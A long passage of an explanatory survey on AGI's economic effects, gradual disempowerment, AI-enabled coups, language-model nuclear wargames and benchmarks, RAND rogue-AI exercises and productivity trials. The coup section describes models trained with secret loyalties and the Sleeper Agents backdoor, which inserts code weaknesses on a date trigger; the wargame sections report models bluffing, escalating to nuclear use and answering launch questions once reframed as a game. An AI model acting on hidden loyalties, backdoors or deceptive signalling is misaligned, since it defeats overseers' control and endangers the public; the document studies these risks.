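They estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20% would be enough, which is ordinary for a Western country. At $50,000 per AI worker, the required rate would be 46%. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and the calculation assumes software that uses its hardware as efficiently as the brain does. It also assumes that an AI can replace the average American worker, even though many Americans work with their hands.

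AI that did research would strengthen the effect. Suppose a 1% increase in capital, including AI workers, raises output by β% with existing technology. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an earlier estimate that a lasting 1% increase in research effort improves American technology by about 0.32%. If β + 0.32 is more than 1, which requires β to be above 0.68, each round of investment funds a proportionally larger one and growth keeps accelerating. Economists often assume that β would be 1 in a fully automated economy, since a second identical set of factories should produce as much as the first.

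Even without either mechanism, automating a large part of the economy within a few years could cause a temporary surge in growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections, including shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for being served by other people. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only if governments around the world cooperated for a long time. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They base this estimate on judgement rather than calculating it from the models, which they apply far outside the conditions economists have tested.

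Cheap AI workers would probably lower wages. If an employer could install an AI worker for $15,000, people doing the same job couldn't earn much more than the cost of owning and running it.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024) examine wages more closely in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Their model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as technology improves. AGI arrives when the threshold passes the last task, since Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can do every task a human can.

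In the model, automation raises wages at first. Machines produce plenty of what they can make, so work that only people can do becomes scarce and well paid. Wages fall when the range of tasks machines can do grows faster than companies can build machines. There are then too few machines for all the automated tasks, so some people have to do those tasks as well, in direct competition with machines. Because workers can change jobs freely, everybody's pay falls to what a machine earns.

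With the model's starting values, if nobody built any more machines, wages would fall to about 36% of their original level once technology could automate 82% of tasks. Building more machines postpones this collapse and can prevent it if enough tasks remain unautomated. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also argues that fast enough automation can lower wages even if it never reaches every task.

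Korinek and Suh simulated four futures:

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | shrink by 1% a year | grows about 2% a year | rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | none after 20 years | eventually grows 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | none after 5 years | takes off sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | fall suddenly, then slowly | rises with automation and investment | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

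In the long run, the model has a best speed for workers. Wages grow fastest when technology takes over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. They grow more slowly at higher rates, and above 18% they eventually collapse. These percentages depend on the same assumptions as the 18% growth rate, which comes from

growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η measures how reluctant people are to put off spending. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. The result that wages collapse under full automation depends much less on these values, and not at all on how much people save.

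When Korinek and Suh gave scarce land and minerals a 10% share of income, wages peaked after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and growth eventually stopped. Automating research instead raised wages along with other incomes. A society could also keep labour scarce by reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people.

Low wages in the model don't necessarily mean poverty. Its single representative household does all the work and owns all the machines, so it becomes very rich. Real households own very different amounts of capital, and many own almost none. Whether they would share in the growth depends on taxes and how ownership is distributed, which the model leaves out.

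### Bottlenecks

If some work always needs people, it limits the gain from automating the rest. Suppose a share *a* of the work becomes A times as productive and the remainder becomes B times as productive. Output is then multiplied by

Y = 1 / (a/A + (1 − a)/B)

A surveyor's typical job might need eight hours at a computer and two hours on a building site, so that *a* is 0.8. If AI does the computer work instantly and the site visit still takes two hours, A is infinite and B is 1. The job then takes two hours instead of ten, so the surveyor can finish five times as many jobs. An AI that did the computer work only ten times as fast would already raise output 3.6-fold. After that, a quicker way to inspect buildings would raise output much more than a better AI would.

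Jones and Tonetti, who are economists at Stanford, call such tasks "weak links" and use a more general formula. If AI makes an unlimited amount of the work that now accounts for a share *s* of costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well an abundance of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Small changes in σ greatly change the predicted growth. When σ is 0.5 and *s* is 80%, output again rises fivefold. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it only doubles, but at 0.75 it rises 125-fold. They cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour as a whole, but nobody has measured σ for an economy with AGI.

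Many definitions of AGI cover only mental work. Jones and Tonetti suppose that such work accounts for a third of GDP and that AI can do an unlimited amount of it. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by about 19% (their draft gives 18%). The gain is small partly because the formula leaves everyone who used to do the mental work idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Neither figure includes anything the AI might invent, such as robots that could do the remaining jobs.

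The history of computing gives the argument some support. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. When machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. The results look the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people. Slow growth over the next few decades would therefore be poor evidence that full automation is impossible.

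In the model, if all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes a real economy when income becomes infinite, but it shows that weak links can delay explosive growth without preventing it. This scenario also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical rate, so the American economy would have to catch up with the model.

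The historical estimates behind the simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks American industries had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The Markus' Academy summary of their February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of past growth to automation, while in the March draft, stopping automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of later productivity growth in private business.

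Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to these bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts the economists' view. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and bottlenecks to matter less, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

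Both sides could be right about different kinds of AGI. A system that could do all work, including physical work, would leave no weak links, while one limited to mental work would leave many, at least until it designed good robots and factories built them.

Workers benefit from doing tasks that are weak links. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wanted medical schools to stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones thinks that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its pay, but automating all of them lowers it, as may happen to Uber drivers. Workers can therefore see no harm from automation for years, then lose pay when the last of their tasks are automated.

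Jones adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its dangers, because a person who wants to do harm only has to break one link. An AI that is superhuman at programming might do little for GDP because houses still need builders, but a criminal could use the same AI to attack the financial system.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the best-known case for gradual change, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects. They distinguish between the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption and diffusion of those products. A breakthrough in methods can happen in a few months, but they expect its economic effects to take decades.

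Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after engineers had put a small motor on each machine, rearranged the factory floor and changed how people worked. AI also faces limits that electricity mostly didn't. Hospitals can't safely learn from mistakes as quickly as software developers can, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used sepsis prediction tool that researchers found missed two-thirds of cases.

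"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will move into jobs that mostly involve directing and checking AI. This implies that wages would follow the pattern of earlier automation, in which pay fell sharply in some occupations but rose on average. It also implies that society has time to adjust, so the paper favors making institutions more resilient over restricting who may build AI.

One good reply is that people don't always wait for their institutions to adopt AI. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many doctors were already consulting chatbots on their own initiative. New companies can also use AI from the start, without having to reorganise. If a firm of ten people and thousands of AI agents can undercut a large insurer, customers can switch to it without waiting for the insurer's slow committees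 to approve changes.

The most serious reply is that an AI company can automate its own research without persuading any hospital or factory to change. If that quickly led to much better AI, the world might face a very capable system before it had finished adopting the previous one. Such a system could also do much of the reorganising that adoption requires, as an AGI might in an army.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even with better methods, real-world experiments take time and the knowledge an AI needs may not be written down. Their argument is most convincing for medicine, construction and other work in which mistakes can kill people or the law requires a licensed person, and less convincing for software and office services, where a customer can try a new supplier in an afternoon. If they are right, regulated industries should keep changing slowly however fast benchmark scores rise. If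 very small firms rapidly replaced large ones, that would be strong evidence against their argument.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could gradually lose control of its future through a long series of sensible decisions to replace people with AI. The process they describe would not require any AI to rebel or deceive anyone.

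According to one argument, institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and all of these can strike, emigrate or disobey. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI filled these roles more cheaply, people would have less to withhold, and institutions could neglect them with fewer consequences.

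Competition would make it hard to resist replacing people with AGI. A company that kept expensive human managers might lose to one that didn't, and a government might fear falling behind a rival state. If people lost influence in one area, they would also find it harder to regain it in another. For example, companies that earned most of the income could pay for lobbying and persuasive media, and voters would have to rely on those same media to decide whether to restrain the companies.

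The argument therefore depends on three claims beyond the arrival of capable AI: institutions treat people well in large part because they depend on them, competition overrides the wishes of those in charge, and people don't use their remaining power in time. The third is the easiest to doubt, because citizens of a democracy would keep their votes after losing their jobs and could vote to tax AI companies. Jones notes that explosive growth would create enormous wealth to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. Pensioners, for example, have plenty of political influence even though they do little paid work.

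Pensioners, however, live in states that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to become pensioners. Countries that depend on oil revenue may be a better comparison, because a government that sells oil needs less tax from its citizens and might be able to ignore them. Michael Ross found in 2001 that states dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over a much longer period, reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

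On the other side, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed the wealthy most heavily after conscripting millions of ordinary men for the world wars. People demanded that the rich contribute too, and states that needed soldiers had to take this demand seriously. This supports the idea that being needed gives people bargaining power, but it doesn't show that they lose everything when they are no longer needed.

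The history suggests that established democracies might keep serving people whose work they didn't need, while weaker ones might not. No state has ever been able to do without nearly everybody's work, so the history can't show what would happen if one could. Signs of such a change could be observed earlier, including a fall in the share of government revenue that comes from wages and the spread of AI decisions that officials can legally overrule but no longer understand well enough to challenge.

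### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. Such a coup would be deliberate, whereas the process that Kulveit and his colleagues describe needs no planning.

A leader who wants to take power illegally has always needed other people's help. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, many of them were slow to follow orders, and lawmakers got into the building and voted down the decree within hours. Soldiers in most coups also watch what other soldiers do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed when the plotters convince the rest of the army that they have already won. With robots and AI officials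 that simply followed orders, a leader would not face this reluctance or have to convince anyone.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could order the armed forces to use AI systems that obey him personally, perhaps with efficiency or an emergency as the excuse.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could train a hidden allegiance into a model, which would behave normally until the government relied on it.
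- **Exclusive access.** A few people at the leading AI company could use its best model to plan, persuade and hack at a level that nobody else could match.

Secret loyalty is the easiest to study with present models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when its instructions said the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they said it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective. The fourth team did not have this access and failed to find it. Hidden behaviour can therefore survive standard safety training, but investigators with good access have a fair chance of discovering it. Neither experiment tested anything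 as complicated as loyalty to a person over several years.

Open loyalty depends much more on machines that can replace troops and police, because software alone can't do physical work such as arresting a judge. For some time, a leader would still need soldiers for that work and engineers to maintain the robots, and any of them could refuse. But a plotter wouldn't have to replace everyone. AI that handled surveillance, communications and planning could let a few thousand loyal people do work that once took a whole army.

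Rivals might also have capable AI. A coup is harder if the courts, the legislature and several branches of the armed forces use systems from different suppliers than if a single company supplies them all. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the leading developer is and how fast AI is improving.

Another objection is that the plotters might not control their own AI. An AGI that refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, since every copy would refuse. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse such orders and to let outside auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that no official or executive be able to direct the most capable systems alone.

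These measures partly conflict with what armed forces want from a supplier. A commander has good reason to distrust a weapon that might refuse an order as illegal, and Pentagon officials have already complained about an AI company's limits on military use. The terms of government contracts are therefore useful evidence about the risk. A state that insists on AI that cannot refuse orders gives up one of the few protections that could replace the reluctance of human soldiers.

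## Wargames and simulated crises

No government has faced an AGI, and no two countries have fought a nuclear war, so researchers use games to study both. In some, language models play national leaders, which provides evidence of how current models behave under a particular set of rules. In others, officials and analysts respond to an imagined AGI crisis, and their responses are evidence of what people would want to know and do in one. The US Air Force has also raced AI planning tools against human staff, which is closer to an ordinary product test.

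### Three models with nuclear weapons

The best-known game between models is in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

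In every turn, each model

1. assesses the situation, its opponent and its own judgement;
2. predicts the opponent's next move;
3. announces a signal, which is what it claims it will do;
4. privately chooses an action from a ladder of 30, which runs from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

The program reveals both actions at once, so neither side can wait to see what the other does. Because signals and actions are separate, Payne could measure bluffing. Claude did what it had signaled 84% of the time at the lower levels of the ladder, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had signaled.

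The program also creates accidents. When a model chooses an action at the nuclear level, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the program replaces it with an action up to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knows that it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

### What the 95% figure counts

Press reports often gave 95% as Payne's main result but differed on what it measured. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* treats it as the rate of actual nuclear use. The announcement from King's College London gives 95% for tactical nuclear use but also describes such use as "less common" than threatening it. The confusion starts in the paper, which gives 95% both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use.

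The rates for each model are lower, because a game counts if either side crosses the line:

| Share of its games in which a model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| a threat of strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

"Tactical use" is a loose label because it covers a limited nuclear strike and every rung above it, including two that are only threats against cities. A model that jumped from conventional war to such a threat would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three threats of this kind that came before anyone had used one. If they were in separate games and nobody fired later, the share of games with real use would still be very high, at 17 out of 21 (81%).

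The table also records outcomes, which were not always what a model chose. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and in both an accident turned a lesser choice into all-out war. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, makes the accident rule its main complaint about the study and the headlines. The rule can only escalate actions, so some of the tactical nuclear use may have been accidental too.

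### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against other models and six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won six of six open-ended games and two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the "tactical use" band in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

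In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 threatened Gemini's forces with nuclear weapons on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini took this as more evidence of bluffing and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes. It described them as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident escalated them to strategic war.

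Payne suspects that this pattern comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. He thinks this training made GPT-5.2 very reluctant to escalate, though certain defeat could overcome that reluctance, but he accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. If he is right, a model could look restrained in a safety test with no time limit and behave quite differently in a real emergency.

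The two sets of games differed in more than the deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In one of the deadline scenarios, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told to consider all options because their country faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The best evidence for the deadline itself is a scenario about mining rights, whose text doesn't mention nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there and won both, but two games are a small sample.

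### Did the rules reward escalation?

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins outright. In one 12-turn game, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright, which required a swing of nearly nine points. Outside the game, such a threat might frighten a government into giving up territory, but it doesn't move the border by itself.

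Under this scoring, a side that makes concessions loses ground unless its opponent concedes at least as much. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming." The rules make this less puzzling. The models never saw the numbers behind the ladder, but they saw how the territory changed after each turn.

Payne's best defence is that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The scoring may explain why nuclear use was common overall, but it can't explain why Claude escalated much more readily than GPT-5.2 in open-ended games.

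A game's rules can also affect how often models win with nuclear weapons. In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of models play a strategy game that they can win with nuclear weapons, by conquest, by ultimatum or by making peace. Under the original rules, all 18 matches ended in a nuclear victory. After the designers made enemy bases easier to conquer, among other changes, the share fell to 28 of 36 matches (78%).

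In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe a small experiment that points the same way. They put two AI-run nuclear states into a border crisis and let them set their own aims. The states avoided war, and did so again when one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear use. The experiment also differed from Payne's in that the players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson can't tell which difference mattered. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times to find out, which seems a small effort for such an important question.

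The escalation may also come from the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic texts of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that enemies will believe their threats. Doubts expressed in private rarely reach the training data. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model could have learned a lot about coercion and still use what it learned only when a game gives it something to win.

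Describing a scenario as a game can change a model's behaviour. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in the role of a country that could launch nuclear weapons without risk of retaliation. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Some also recommended a strike far less often when the only change was from English to Japanese.

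### The benchmark with a much lower rate

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from August, reports less alarming results. It uses 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, of which 76 are about escalation in a crisis and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. This produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

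In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

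The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five repeats on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some repeats and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but models showed only a slight preference for particular positions, so the shuffling probably explains little of the disagreement.

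On average, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The gap could reflect prejudice or real differences in doctrine, and the study provides no way to tell which.

Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI software and model testing to the US military. The company therefore has some interest in the conclusion that buyers should test each model carefully. But the researchers have published the scenarios, prompts and answers, so others can check the results.

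### Why the two studies differ so much

GPT-5.2 reached the "tactical use" band in 9 of its 14 games in Payne's study, but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers in the benchmark. Because both studies tested the same model, a difference between models can't explain this contrast.

Much of the gap comes from counting. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne's 95% counts whole games in which either side crossed the line at least once. His games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

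1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Payne's figures can also be converted to a rate per decision. He counts 28 actions in the "tactical use" band or above, leaving out the last turn of each game, and the whole tournament had about 650 choices. If both sides had also crossed that line in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11% of choices. The rate was therefore between 4% and 11%, including threats against cities. That is higher than in the benchmark, but by much less than the headlines suggest.

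The number of nuclear options doesn't explain the rest of the difference. Nuclear options make up 10 of the 30 rungs on Payne's ladder and two of the benchmark's five options, so a model that chose at random would choose one more often in the benchmark. Alarming language probably isn't the main reason either. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear options rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by less for every other model.

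The remaining difference is that Payne's models faced an opponent, while the benchmark's questions involve no enemy who responds and no territory to lose. In Payne's game, one side's escalation usually led to further escalation. After a model reached the "tactical use" band, its opponent backed down on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases. The benchmark is probably a better guide to what happens when a staff officer asks a model for one recommendation, and Payne's game to what might happen if two governments consulted models throughout a long crisis.

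### Earlier studies, and the missing human comparison

Both studies follow 2024 work in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that all five escalated in ways hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. The most escalatory model was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Those models are long out of date, but the result fits Payne's suspicion that this training caused GPT-5.2's restraint.

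Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

Payne's game and the benchmark have no such comparison, so nobody can tell whether recommending a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of these scenarios is reckless or roughly what a panel of generals would do. Experts also often disagree with each other, so 43% agreement between repeats would be easier to judge if researchers had asked the same people the same questions five times.

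### People facing a rogue AI

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 participants spend two hours playing leaders, usually senior members of the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025.

The players first learn of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. An AI that acts independently was one of the five security problems on Mitre and Predd's list.

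What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

- **China.** They regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to head off a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI.** They wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

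A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. If it wrongly blamed China, it might start a war with the country whose cooperation it needed most. The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

The players also found that they lacked basic tools. They didn't know which robots and control systems the government could shut down, or which infrastructure to unplug first. Many of the people who could analyse a rogue model work for AI companies. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into machines, while others worried about security and civil rights.

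These findings are useful for planning, but the exercise was designed to look for missing capabilities and plans, and people in an invented emergency will nearly always ask for more capabilities and more plans. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from donors who are worried about AI risk, though it says donors have no influence over its findings. The finding about blame is more convincing than the ones about capabilities and plans, because it came up in every run and follows from the choices themselves.

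### Planning against the clock

In three experiments called DASH, the US Air Force tested whether AI can help staff plan an operation. Each experiment compared AI tools with people using ordinary methods.

In DASH-1, according to Breaking Defense, the tools let a command staff make decisions seven times as fast and led to three times as many valid solutions. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that recommendations in DASH-2 took under ten seconds each, with accuracy "on par" with people. DASH-3, whose results are in the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, asked for more complicated plans that took account of fuel, risk and routes.

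| | AI tools in DASH-3 | Human staff in DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | under 1 minute | about 19 minutes |
| Share of plans judged viable | 97% for the best system | 48% |

The 97% is for the best of several systems, while the 48% is for human staff generally, so the comparison overstates the machines' advantage. An average across all the systems would be more useful to an air force that doesn't yet know which one to buy.

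Generating plans quickly also creates work, because people have to check them. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force says one adjustment would have raised this to over 90%. A commander doesn't need 300 plans for each problem. If 70% were valid, someone who checked them one at a time would need to check fewer than two, on average, to find a valid one. By comparison, checking all 6,000 for a minute each would take 100 hours, and 1,800 would be invalid.

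Human checking only works if the checker can recognise a bad plan. After DASH-2, a two-star general told reporters that AI had produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, 2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release. The officer in charge of DASH-3 said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented facts. However, planning algorithms in other recent tests made subtle errors (Breaking Defense, 2026), which are the kind a tired officer is most likely to miss.

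### From a game to a forecast

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". His concern is that models already advise the people who make strategy. For that advice to cause a nuclear war, several things would have to happen:

chance of war through AI advice = chance of a crisis × chance that leaders consult a model × chance that it recommends nuclear use × chance that they agree

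Games between models provide evidence only about what the models recommend, and the results depend heavily on the rules. Even a model that always recommended a nuclear strike would be harmless if nobody asked it or everybody ignored it. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experiments with people and models together could test how often leaders would take a model's advice under pressure.

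RAND's exercises also provide little evidence about when AGI will arrive. The designers set the Robot Insurgency 12 to 18 months ahead because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to explore what a crisis might look like in the short term. They also told players to assume that technology and world politics would have changed little by then. They chose a rogue AI because they thought the possible harm was large enough to prepare for, not because they had calculated how likely it was.

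The models in these games did not have to be AGIs, either. A more capable system might recognise an opponent's bluff, find a compromise that GPT-5.2 missed, or be much better at winning a nuclear war. A defence ministry that wants to use a current model in a crisis has a more manageable problem, because it can test that model with the ministry's own instructions, documents and tools, in every language its staff use, with and without a deadline, and ask each question more than once.

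## Controlled trials of work, biology, persuasion and hacking

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they have. Benchmarks can't measure it, because they score a model's answers to questions that somebody has already written clearly. Someone with a real problem has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and act on the advice. They might also have found the same help through a search engine.

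A randomised controlled trial measures uplift more directly. Researchers divide people or tasks into two groups at random, allow AI in only one group, and compare the results. If people chose their own group, the most skilled might all choose AI, and their better results would look like an effect of AI.

Trial results become outdated quickly, though, because recruiting people, running the experiment and analysing the data can take most of a year, and AI companies release several new models in that time. A sound result still holds for the model tested, but applying it to a newer one requires guessing how much the differences between them matter.

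### Experienced programmers

The best-known trial of AI at work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited programmers who worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. It wanted real tasks from live projects because most earlier experiments had used artificial ones.

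The 16 programmers had contributed to their projects for several years. Each listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and a lottery decided for each job whether they could use AI. The comparison was therefore between jobs done by the same people. Most of them used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*

The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected it to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. This mistake may matter for longer than the slowdown, since many claims about productivity rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a report on its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

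Self-reports have since become more extreme. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which was then reviewing the company's internal data, considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

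The slowdown was also unusual among trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites earlier trials in which programmers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. In three company trials with a total of 4,867 programmers, those with AI completed about 26% more tasks, and *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) notes that novices gained most. METR's programmers already knew their code extremely well, so they probably had less to gain from an assistant that was less familiar with it.

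### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code (METR, 2026). It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. The confidence intervals below give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

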